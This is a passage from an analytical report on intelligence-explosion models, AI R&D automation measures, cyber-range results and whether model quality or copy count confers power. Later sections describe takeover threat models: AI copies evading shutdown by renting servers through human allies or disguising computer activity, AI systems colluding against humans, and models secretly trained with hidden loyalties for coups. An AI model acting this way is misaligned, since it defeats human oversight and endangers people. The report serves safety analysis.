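| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

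The main estimate of capability returns, 3.45, is less secure than it looks, because the median draw was only 2.01. The main estimate is higher mainly because it uses values for σ and for the distribution of task lengths that are well above the middle of their ranges.

The largest source of uncertainty about whether both conditions hold is how fast efficiency grows. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth, 0.09, comes from a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of the size of the training run.

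The efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without the low estimate, which gets a sixth of the weight, and 0.1 on the low estimate alone. The low estimate measures training efficiency, which isn't the right quantity for the model, but it deserves attention because training runs stop growing on fixed hardware, so gains that depend on larger runs would stop too. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their hardware was growing, and that on fixed hardware they would have a reason to look for different ones.

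Tadepalli concludes from the efficiency bottleneck that regulators could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency gains so that efficiency returns stay at or below 1. In his model, this works however fast capability improves. It would mean lowering efficiency returns by about 6% at the main estimate and by 60% at the top of the interval. Slowing capability improvements would not change the long-run acceleration until capability returns fell below efficiency returns.

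Capability can limit AI research today even if efficiency is the bottleneck in the long run. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and a laboratory could run 4,000 AI researchers per employee. The ceiling on the laboratory's research output would be 5.9 times the work of its staff, far below the available AI labor. At the software growth rates in the calibration, the ceiling would take about three years to catch up with that labor. For most of that time, more capable systems would add more to research than extra copies would, but extra copies would matter more afterwards.

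### Does task length measure difficulty?

To derive α from time horizons, Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, so the real boundary is gradual. He bases the cutoff on a model by Ord in which AI has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. In that model, a system with an eight-hour horizon completes 71% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks.

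A bigger problem is that some short tasks are hard. A researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which experiment to run next, but that decision can determine whether a month of work is useful. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents completed days of engineering without help and still chose experiments too small to answer the question. METR's tasks rarely test such judgment because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates its tasks on 16 features of messy real-world work, and the average task has 3.2. Time horizons may therefore measure progress on the part of research that is easiest to score.

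Tadepalli also has to assume how research work is distributed across task lengths. He uses a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), so a larger k means less of the work is in very long tasks. His value of 1.31 comes from the 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, k drops to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining human-only work instead of 60%.

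The capability condition still holds after this change. Capability returns fall to 1.4 with k = 0.52 and to 1.3 with σ = 0. If both pessimistic values are right, they fall to 0.5.

The longest task in the sample took 18.5 hours, and the best models have nearly reached that length. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Any claim about how quickly AI will take over projects that last weeks or months is therefore an extrapolation. Taken literally, the fitted distribution also implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon can already do 88% of research work. Tadepalli uses only the rate of change, not this level, but the 88% figure is a reason to doubt that METR's tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

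The model also leaves out experimental compute. A research capacity of 207 is an amount of labor, and it would not produce 207 times as much progress if the researchers had to wait for chips. Counting experimental compute as a research input also changes the historical estimate. Total input then grew by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, so the same efficiency gains took more input, which lowers the estimated efficiency returns to 0.8.

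### What another ECI point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues test for a self-sustaining acceleration without dividing research into tasks. They follow a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1.

Return to research × gain in effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

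They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

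The available evidence suggests a gain smaller than 15% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

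Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from employees' reports about themselves. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of 1.4-fold to twofold, or 2% to 4% per point. Labor is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the total, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making it four times as productive adds only 3% per point.

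But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. One cited estimate, covering every kind of software improvement, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold 7%, below the 9% from the self-reports. But research inputs may now be growing faster, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

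The gain from a better model also depends on how much of the research AI does. In the formula K × C^γ, capability multiplies the AI workforce, so the gain per ECI point equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Laboratories don't publish that share. If it is 10% and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, the gain is only 1.5% to 3% per point. For the gain to reach 15%, inference would need to be half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

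### When more spending on agents stops helping

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model with a loop for inference efficiency, which lets the lab run more AI labor on the same chips. The contributions of the two loops add up, so a strong capability loop can make up for a weak inference loop. Tadepalli concludes the opposite, that neither can replace the other, largely because he classifies improvements differently. When a model gets better at work it could already do, the gain counts as higher capability in K × C^γ, while Tadepalli counts it as more AI labor.

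A METR experiment suggests that the inference loop is currently weak. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The researchers estimated from interviews with contributors that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents made their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including chips for experiments.

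Cunningham and colleagues explain this result by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly takes all the apples it can reach, and spending more on it doesn't make it taller. A better model could reach higher branches. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on one problem and doesn't rule out larger gains from a team. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents made more progress when they could read each other's results.

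Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to accelerate some kinds of research much more than others. An agent can easily test whether a piece of code runs faster, but testing a new model design may require a large training run. This could lead to growth spurts that end when the easy component can't be improved any further. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed.

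### Coding labor and research taste

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try. AI has advanced quickly in engineering. On one benchmark of AI systems' ability to reproduce results, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats coding labor and research taste as separate inputs. In the December 2025 version of its model, coding labor and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company completes. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.

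Suppose a company completes 1,000 experiments a month and 10 of them lead to an improvement. Its chips are almost fully occupied, so doubling the number of AI coders allows only 1,100 experiments and 11 improvements. If a better system instead chooses experiments that are three times as likely to succeed, the company gets 30 improvements from 1,000 experiments without adding chips or AI coders.

This system would be worth much less in Tadepalli's model. Choosing experiments would be one group of tasks among many, and doing them better than any human would count as extra labor on those tasks. If they made up 10% of research, tripling the useful work on them would raise total output by only 8% at σ = 0.61. In the AI Futures model, by contrast, taste multiplies the value of everything the coders do. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

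Multiplication seems to better describe the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents' competent engineering was worth little because they had designed the research badly. The multiplication can't continue indefinitely, since even a perfect researcher can't learn more from an experiment than it reveals.

Some evidence suggests that AI's taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions made by people with those made by Claude. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's decision was better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The percentage doesn't measure how much better the decisions were, and Anthropic was testing its own model.

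Estimates also differ on how much faster labor alone would help. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that speeding up labor fivefold would be enough, and understands the AI Futures model to imply about eightfold. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, where the pace rises with the square root of thinking speed, researchers would need to think only four times as fast. If Anthropic is right, a company needs faster coders much less than it needs better research decisions or more compute.

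### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced a more direct measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index. The company sorted its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The ratings drew on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

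"Leads" means level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI does most of a task under a person's supervision. The 26% therefore does not measure α, because work that Claude leads still takes some of a person's time.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that there is no standard method for other laboratories to publish comparable figures.

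Weighting by staff time could also distort the trend if Anthropic updates the weights. Suppose people divide their time equally among ten tasks, and AI then takes over five of them, cutting the time people spend on those by 90%. The automated tasks would make up half of the work by the old weights but only 9% by the new ones, so the index could fall even though AI was doing more.

Outside evidence is limited. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

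Even so, the index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. If work at AL4 counts as automated, the share left to people fell from nearly 100% in February to 74% in August, or by about 0.6 log points a year. His calculation from task lengths gives 2.5 a year. With the slower rate and his other inputs unchanged, capability returns would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45, too low for an explosion. Six months of self-ratings from one company are weak evidence against his estimate, and the result depends on which level counts as automated. If AL3, close collaboration with a person, also counted, less than 10% of the work would be left to people.

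## Which quantity matters for power?

Power here means the ability to get one's way against opposition. States, companies, small groups of people and populations of AI systems acting together can all have it. Better AI makes an actor more powerful only if it helps the actor win contests, and contests differ in what it takes to win them.

The quality of the best system decides contests in which one side can do something that the other can't do at any scale. If one state's best AI system can break a cipher and its rival's can't, the rival gains nothing by running ten times as many copies of its system. Other contests depend on volume. If two governments have AI systems that can find faults in software, the one with more total AI cognitive labor can check more of its own code.

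Best-system quality and total cognitive labor can both matter in a single conflict. An attacker has to find only one way into a network, which may take a very capable system but few copies. The defender has to find and close every way in, across thousands of machines, so it needs a system nearly as good and many more copies.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The best-known argument that quality determines power comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argues that a superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, through "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky summarizes these in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The system could design better AI, break into software around the world, manipulate people and quickly make a fortune. It could also invent weapons that are cheap to build and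 able to defeat human armies, and plan well enough to avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop.

Bostrom argues that whether the leader gets a decisive lead depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader finishes it before the rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the two go through the same stages at nearly the same time, and neither gets a decisive lead.

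Chan and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states, companies and branches of government. In their view, existing checks on power fail once one actor can think far better and get far more done than everyone else. An intelligence explosion might turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Thinking better seems to be a matter of quality, but getting more done also takes labor, so this version of the argument doesn't rely on quality alone.

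### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. He imagines a single system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. If the training run lasted a year, the same chips could run all of these copies at once. If it lasted three months, the developer would have needed four times as many chips, which could run well over a billion copies at once.

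As Karnofsky points out, several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves, but only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to reach billions, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

This hardware didn't exist at the end of 2025. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, the chips Epoch AI assumed OpenAI was using to run models could have supported about 1.2 million copies. All the world's AI chips then operating, used equally well, could have supported roughly 39 million. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be enough for 300 million in less than two years.

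The number of copies is the least doubtful part of Karnofsky's argument. He also assumes that each copy has human-like skill in research and planning, so quality must reach the human level before numbers matter. He assumes too that the systems cooperate to try to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would, because he is asking only whether they could succeed.

Karnofsky thinks a large AI population would probably find ways to keep running if people tried to switch off its servers. It might recruit human allies to rent property and servers in their own names, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. From a few safe sites, it could earn money, develop weapons and take over other people's computer systems. He also argues that AI systems wouldn't need bodies, since they could pay or persuade people to act for them, or operate robots and military equipment.

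Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could overpower the rest. Karnofsky accepts this for conflicts between human groups, but says it wouldn't protect people if the AI systems side with each other against them. He writes that what matters then is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

His answer assumes that AI systems would cooperate, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but models trained separately by competing companies might not. If half of the world's AI systems helped people defend themselves, the total number of AI systems would be a poor predictor of who would win. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Chan and colleagues describe, showed that some cooperation is already possible.

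Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few human-level systems. He doesn't think this would be safe, because a single copy that escaped could rent or break into servers and multiply. The danger would then depend on how many copies the world's poorly protected hardware could hold, rather than how many were running at the start.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has some of the clearest evidence of a threshold. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps to get from an initial foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

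According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the steps on average and never reached the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 in a later AISI test. Kimi K3, an open model that anyone can download, finished in 1 of 10, according to the US standards agency NIST.

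| Model | Attempts that reached the end | Average steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that a model can't do something. If Opus 4.6 had a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt, it would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. Kimi K3 completed only one more step on average, and it finished once. So Opus 4.6 may well have just needed more attempts, in which case enough copies of it could have replaced the better model.

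Whether extra attempts help also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attacker makes attempts one at a time, and after each failure there is a 20% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts then has a 68% chance of succeeding before the defender notices. For a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance is 5%, however many copies the attacker could run. Without detection, both would succeed eventually. Detection can therefore make the quality of the model matter more than the number of copies.

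A harder test later in 2026 produced a much sharper threshold. AISI designed a network called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra's real success rate were 75%, it would have a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

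The winning models needed very little labor. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used enough inference each day to cover the cost of three such runs. Once a model can do a task like this, an actor's compute mainly determines how many networks it could attack or test at the same time.

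### From a simulation to a real network

AISI can't tell from the 32-step test whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organization, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has gained access to them.

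Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to an attack. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most real organizations, didn't rely on cloud services. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that would normally stop a customer from using the models this way.

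Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The result is better evidence of how the models compare than of whether they could break into such organizations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a test that the two newer models passed, so the difference in quality was real, even if a defended network would have stopped all three.

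### Good models spread faster than chips

Being first to cross a capability threshold gives an actor power only until others cross it. Edwards and Emberson found in a May 2026 analysis, cited by Chan and colleagues, that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model in that comparison, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on simulated networks.

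Open models can also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An actor that accepts last year's quality can therefore complete about 45 times as many of these tasks for the same money.

The best system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 14 points a year, so an open model four months behind the best released model scores about 5 points lower. The real gap may be wider, because developers use new models internally before they release them. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, outsiders with an open model are seven months behind the company, or about 8 points.

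The same lag would mean much more during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lag would amount to 47 points. Matching such a lead would take from about 1,000 to more than a million copies for every copy the leader ran, according to the available estimates of the quality-quantity exponent, γ. That is far beyond the range in which Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra inference could make up for a weaker model on most language tasks. An ordinary lead of a few months would therefore be enough for Bostrom's scenario if progress became fast and the lag didn't shrink.

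Chips don't spread in the same way, because they can't be downloaded. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who was using the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, when roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Epoch AI describes the estimates as tentative, and those for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies use many of their chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts or ads to show people.

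| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10% to 15% |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | At least 6% |
| Meta's frontier AI division | Roughly 1 million | 5% to 7% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | About 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total, and all five developers combined had less than half. The rest was divided among smaller AI developers, companies that run open models, and many uses unrelated to language models.

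Even so, compute is distributed much more unequally than quality. A university or criminal group with 1,000 H100s can download a four-month-old open model, but OpenAI has about 1,700 times as many chips. To match OpenAI's total AI labor, the smaller group would need a model 25 to 50 ECI points better than OpenAI's, or roughly two to three and a half years of progress.

Epoch AI also expects the distribution of AI compute to become more unequal. If the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

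However, a company can use chips without controlling them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, its competitor. The owner of the chips could in principle refuse to renew a contract, and a government could order the owner to stop serving a customer. Nobody can take back an open model once people have copied it.

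### A 5-point lead against four times the compute

Suppose company A's model scores 5 ECI points higher than company B's, which is about the best closed model's lead over the best open one, and B has four times as much inference compute. If copies of both models need the same amount of compute, each of A's copies is worth 2.1 to 4.5 of B's in the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Exponent γ | Copies of B's model worth one of A's | A's total labor as a share of B's |
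| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 0.20 | 2.7 | 68% |
| 0.28 | 4.1 | 101% |
| 0.30 | 4.5 | 112% |

B has more total AI labor over most of the range, but A is slightly ahead at the top. If A's newer model also needs twice as much compute per copy, B is ahead at every value in the table. These totals alone are not enough to predict which company would win a particular contest.

Suppose A has enough compute for 100 attempts at a difficult task and B has enough for 400. A's model succeeds in 30% of attempts, so A can expect 30 successes. The number B can expect depends on how often its weaker model succeeds at the task.

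| B's success rate | Successes B can expect | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 40 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B's success rate is 10%, its extra compute more than makes up for its weaker model. If the rate is 1%, A gets many more successes, which matters if the companies are competing to find as many software faults as possible. But if one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof that both want to use, B is almost as well placed as A. A has a power that B lacks only on tasks where B's success rate is close to zero.

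If the best system keeps improving at its recent pace and B stays 5 points behind, B will reach A's present level in a little over four months, but by then A will have moved on to harder tasks. A therefore has each new ability for about four months before anyone else does. It could use that time to repair weaknesses that B will soon be able to exploit, or to try to make its lead permanent, for example by damaging B's data centers. Whether a temporary lead becomes lasting power depends on whether A can do anything in four months that would be hard to reverse.

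A's lead may also be uneven across tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the wider economy, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. A could therefore be 5 points ahead overall because its model writes better code, even if B's model is just as good at planning a military operation or persuading a politician.

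### When rulers need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay or leak a plan to cancel an election. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help.

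They describe several routes. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person, so every institution that later used the models would rely on agents with a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use their abilities in hacking, planning or weapons design before anyone else had those abilities.

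The last route depends on the quality of the best system, because that system has to pass a threshold. Open models that are only months behind make it harder to keep a lead in quality. They would help less against a ruler who had already replaced the army and civil service, because citizens with an equally good model still wouldn't control any weapons or government computers.

In the other cases, the number of copies seems less likely to be the limit. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 people to carry out an illegal plan, and AI systems can take over 90,000 of their jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware could supply 7 million digital workers in 2025, so those jobs would take up about 1% of them. The 10,000 people whose work AI can't do are a much bigger obstacle, because they can still stop the plan if their work is essential. Organizing a refusal among 10,000 people may also be easier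 than among 100,000. People lose the ability to stop the plan by refusing only when AI is good enough to do all the essential jobs, including the physical ones.

Copying a model also copies its loyalties. A general who plans a coup has to win over officers one at a time, and any of them might report him. But if someone trains a model to be loyal to the general and institutions then run a million copies, every copy shares that loyalty. Likewise, if a developer trains a model to refuse to help with a coup, every copy should refuse, so a ruler can't look for a few that are willing. A requirement that government AI systems follow the law, which Chan and colleagues suggest as one option, could therefore matter more than the number of systems a government runs.

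### Matter, law and rivals

An AI system that designs a better missile in an afternoon still needs a factory to make it. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because running experiments, sourcing special materials and complying with regulation all take time. An actor with a lead in AI is therefore likely to gain power first where it needs few physical resources, such as in hacking, persuasion and finance.

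The delays don't affect attackers and defenders equally. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer each dose of vaccine. A defender with a better model and more copies of it could therefore still lose. In computer security, by contrast, both sides can work at machine speed, although organizations may be slow to install the fixes their AI systems recommend.

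Law limits companies more than it limits governments. A data center needs land, electricity and permits, and a court can order its owner to shut it down. Whoever controls these legal powers can use them for their own benefit. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly drafted controls on AI research to slow every developer except the one it favored.

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI has a reason to threaten or attack first, while it still can. It can estimate the rival's compute fairly well, because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity, but it can't judge the quality of an unreleased model this way. It might therefore attack because it wrongly believes the rival is pulling ahead, or fail to notice a real lead.
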